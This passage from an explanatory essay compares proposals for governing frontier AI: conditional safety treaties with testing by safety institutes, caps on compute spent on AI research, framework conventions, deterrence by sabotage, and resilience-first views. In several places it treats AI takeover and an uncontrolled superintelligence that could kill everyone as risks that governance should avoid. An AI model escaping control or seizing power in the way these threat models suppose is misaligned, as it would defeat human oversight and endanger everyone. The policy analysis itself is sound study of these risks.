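4. The institutes test the model at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. They may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core.
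5. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the state must make sure that development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it would have to include the United States and China. It has no exemption for a joint laboratory.

Its great advantage over a fixed cap is that harmless models could go ahead. The main objection is that tests cannot certify that a model is safe. Results can change a lot with the wording of the test questions, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. Even a good audit would let some dangerous models through if it had to examine enough of them. If an audit catches a dangerous model 95% of the time, and developers submit 20 such models over several years, the chance of catching them all is

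0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If all the tests shared a blind spot, the result could be much worse.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues describe, points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether novices do better with the model's help. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, though they accept that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

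Scholefield and colleagues mostly agree with Miotti and Wasil, because the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If the institutes applied that rule strictly, they could approve almost no model whose dangers they did not understand, and the threshold would work like a compute cap until the science improved. If they applied it loosely, the treaty would allow most of what companies do now. The choice between a cap and a conditional treaty may therefore matter less than how sceptical the institutes are.

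When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official safety institute, only five institutions that shared the functions of one. This is a practical problem because an order to pause would need a single body with the authority to give it. Scholefield and colleagues also see a case for having an international institution carry out inspections, to reduce suspicion between states.

Two proposals from late 2026 take a similar approach. Wagman suggests a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two powers to trust each other. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they propose constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI that outsiders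 can verify and audit. Focusing on process avoids some of the weaknesses of compute as a measure. But restraint is rational only for a government that fears catastrophe enough or expects to be caught if it cheats, and better auditing can only increase the expectation of being caught.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

A cap on training runs still lets companies use the rest of their chips to find better training methods, and the cap must then be lowered as those methods improve. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed directly limiting how much computing power companies use for this research. Its proposals followed a July letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

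In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose starting with the audited disclosures that Lifland describes, then capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from about two-thirds to a fifth, and the company uses most of the freed chips to serve customers and some for safety research.

A company that cut this research from 66% to 15% of its compute would have 4.4 times less compute for it. If the company's total compute tripled every year, it would reach any given amount of research compute about 16 months later. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something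 more lasting, such as MIRI's agreement.

Washington would probably prefer a limit on the share of compute each country uses for research to a limit on the size of training runs. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers this advantage more important than a lead of a few months in research. If both countries held research to 15% of their compute, the ratio would still be nine to one. China would prefer a cap on training runs, because the same maximum would apply to both countries and the American advantage in compute would matter less.

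Verification would be easier in one way, because auditors would check totals instead of having to find a single hidden run. But the totals would be imprecise. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic auditing method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies wanted to evade, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company allowed 15% could be using 21%. At a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about half a day. These disclosures could therefore support a slowdown, but could not by themselves enforce a cap as low as MIRI's. Auditors would also have to decide which research makes models more capable, as MIRI's research ban would also require.

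The same group's more ambitious plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The forum summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal between the United States and China. Frontier training centres would publish their methods, several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability, and rivals could destroy chips made after the deal if it broke down. The MAGIC laboratory would instead concentrate development in one place and keep it secret. Openness makes cheating easier to spot and spreads safety research, but it also gives better training methods to anyone with hidden chips.

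In August the group added that starting with American rules alone might be better. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse methods to steal. It would slow China only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American progress.

### One treaty or several instruments

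A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves most detailed obligations to later agreements, called protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer this form, according to Scholefield and colleagues, because separate treaties for each issue could leave AI law fragmented. A convention could also set strict terms where governments agree and leave the rest vague. Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them, and set up the verification body immediately, so that the convention doesn't stay vague. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols for their own framework convention, covering AI's benefits, its risks and how the world should make decisions about it.

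The letter's four parts would fit this form easily, with a protocol for each. But a state could then join the laboratory and API protocols and stay out of the one on the compute cap, so the convention would have to make the benefits conditional on accepting the limits.

The record of framework conventions is mixed. Governments adopted one on the ozone layer in 1985 and followed it with the Montreal Protocol two years later. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The two conventions took the same form, but limits on greenhouse gases cost more than limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and a compute cap looks more like the expensive case.

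Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation, instead of a single global treaty, to set standards and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, already puts similar pressure on governments without a treaty, because banks are wary of the countries on its lists. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them.

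*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the idea to hardware. States without a certified regulator could not import advanced chips, and the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training in a joint project. The import rule would put strong pressure on most countries, which can't make their own advanced chips, but little on the United States and China, the two that matter most. No one could credibly threaten to cut the United States off from American chips, and China is building its own chip industry to escape such pressure. Certification would therefore work for other countries once the United States and China had agreed, but it could not replace their agreement.

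Soft law, meaning standards and promises that are not legally binding, is the easiest to agree on. Some researchers recommend it because they think a treaty is out of reach for now, and hope that shared norms will lead to one later. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 UN member states met alongside companies and researchers in Geneva in July, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Promises like the White House commitment can change what companies do when keeping them requires little sacrifice. They are poorly suited to a compute cap, because a company that kept its promise would fall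 behind rivals that did not.

### The case for not seeking limits

Another design would rely mainly on deterrence between the great powers, as proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state should try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it knows its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, eventually bomb data centres. They believe the great powers are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

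The strength of the idea is that it needs no signatures, trust or agreed number of FLOP, and applies even to a state that would never join a treaty. But a rival has to know where the line is and when a project is close to it. That is harder than detecting a missile launch, because a new training method may exist only in a few researchers' files. Without inspectors, a government that received a warning would have to either ignore it or attack on weak evidence. MIRI also keeps sabotage and force as a last resort, so the disagreement is about whether to have agreed limits and inspections first. Treaty supporters have the better argument here, as long as inspectors can get in.

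Other critics think arms control suits AI badly. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who both contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argued in 2023 that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and both armies and businesses use it widely. To detect cheating, inspectors then have to examine many sites closely, which exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. AI closely fits both conditions. Some American critics add that the United States would obey because its courts would enforce the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party could ignore them.

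Supporters have a good reply to the second point, because the MIRI draft would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres and would not rely on Chinese courts. On the incentive to cheat, Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that, unlike nuclear weapons, an uncontrolled superintelligence would also destroy whoever built it, but this argument weakens the incentive only for governments that believe it.

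*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with an earlier dispute over intrusive inspections, in the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number. That summer they instead agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and both went on testing underground for decades. The equivalent for AI would be a high cap that covered only training runs too large to hide. That would be much easier to agree on, but it would leave out the smaller runs that worry MIRI.

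Those who put resilience first doubt that slowing AI should be the main goal. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine its effects. This view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The three also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, defences that depend on restricting access to such models will fail, while better-protected software, hospitals and power grids would help no matter who had the model or where it came from. They think many heads of AI companies wrongly treat superintelligence as all-powerful, and that some of the industry's strongest critics concentrate on slowing AI down because they make the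 same mistake.

They have some evidence. When frontier AI agents tried open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, which suggests that AI may take longer to automate its own development than many forecasts assume. But such results could go out of date quickly.

Treaty supporters can accept most of this for misuse and accidents, where societies can recover and learn. They disagree about superintelligence, because MIRI believes that one uncontrolled system could kill everyone, making recovery impossible. The two approaches are still partly compatible, since resilience takes years to build and Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time. How much to give up for that time depends mainly on how likely an unrecoverable disaster is.

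### How should a halt end?

Even people who want a halt disagree about when it should stop.

| Proposal | When the limits would end |
|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | When an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build superintelligence safely |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | When adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |
| *A Narrow Path* | Aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years |
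| MIRI draft | When development can proceed without the risks, possibly after decades |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | No full halt, but slower progress towards superintelligence around 2040 |

A fixed end date is clear, and it reassures governments that they are not giving up advanced AI for ever. But the date could arrive before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely. A condition such as "when it is safe" avoids that problem, but someone has to judge whether the world has met it. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades if necessary. A state that doubted the danger would see this as a permanent ban in disguise. As a compromise, the parties could agree on a fixed period and set up a new body at its start to work out the conditions for resuming.

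The default matters as much as the condition. Either the United States or China can prolong the halt indefinitely if both must agree to end it, and either can end it if both must agree to renew it. A country would want the halt to expire by default if it expected to win a renewed race, and to continue if it expected to lose.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a different objection to a pause, that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development as security and resilience allow, but admits that nobody has yet defined how to do this. A compute cap could indeed lead to a worse position. If a 10²⁴ cap ended overnight in a world with enough chips for runs of 10²⁷, the next models could use a thousand times as much compute as the treaty had allowed, and companies would race to be first.

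The parties could avoid that jump by raising the cap gradually. If they tripled it every six months, they would need seven steps, or about three and a half years, to pass 10²⁷. Inspectors could test the new models before each step, and the parties could stop at any level where the tests went badly. The parties would rely on the same imperfect tests as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, though with more years of research behind those tests.
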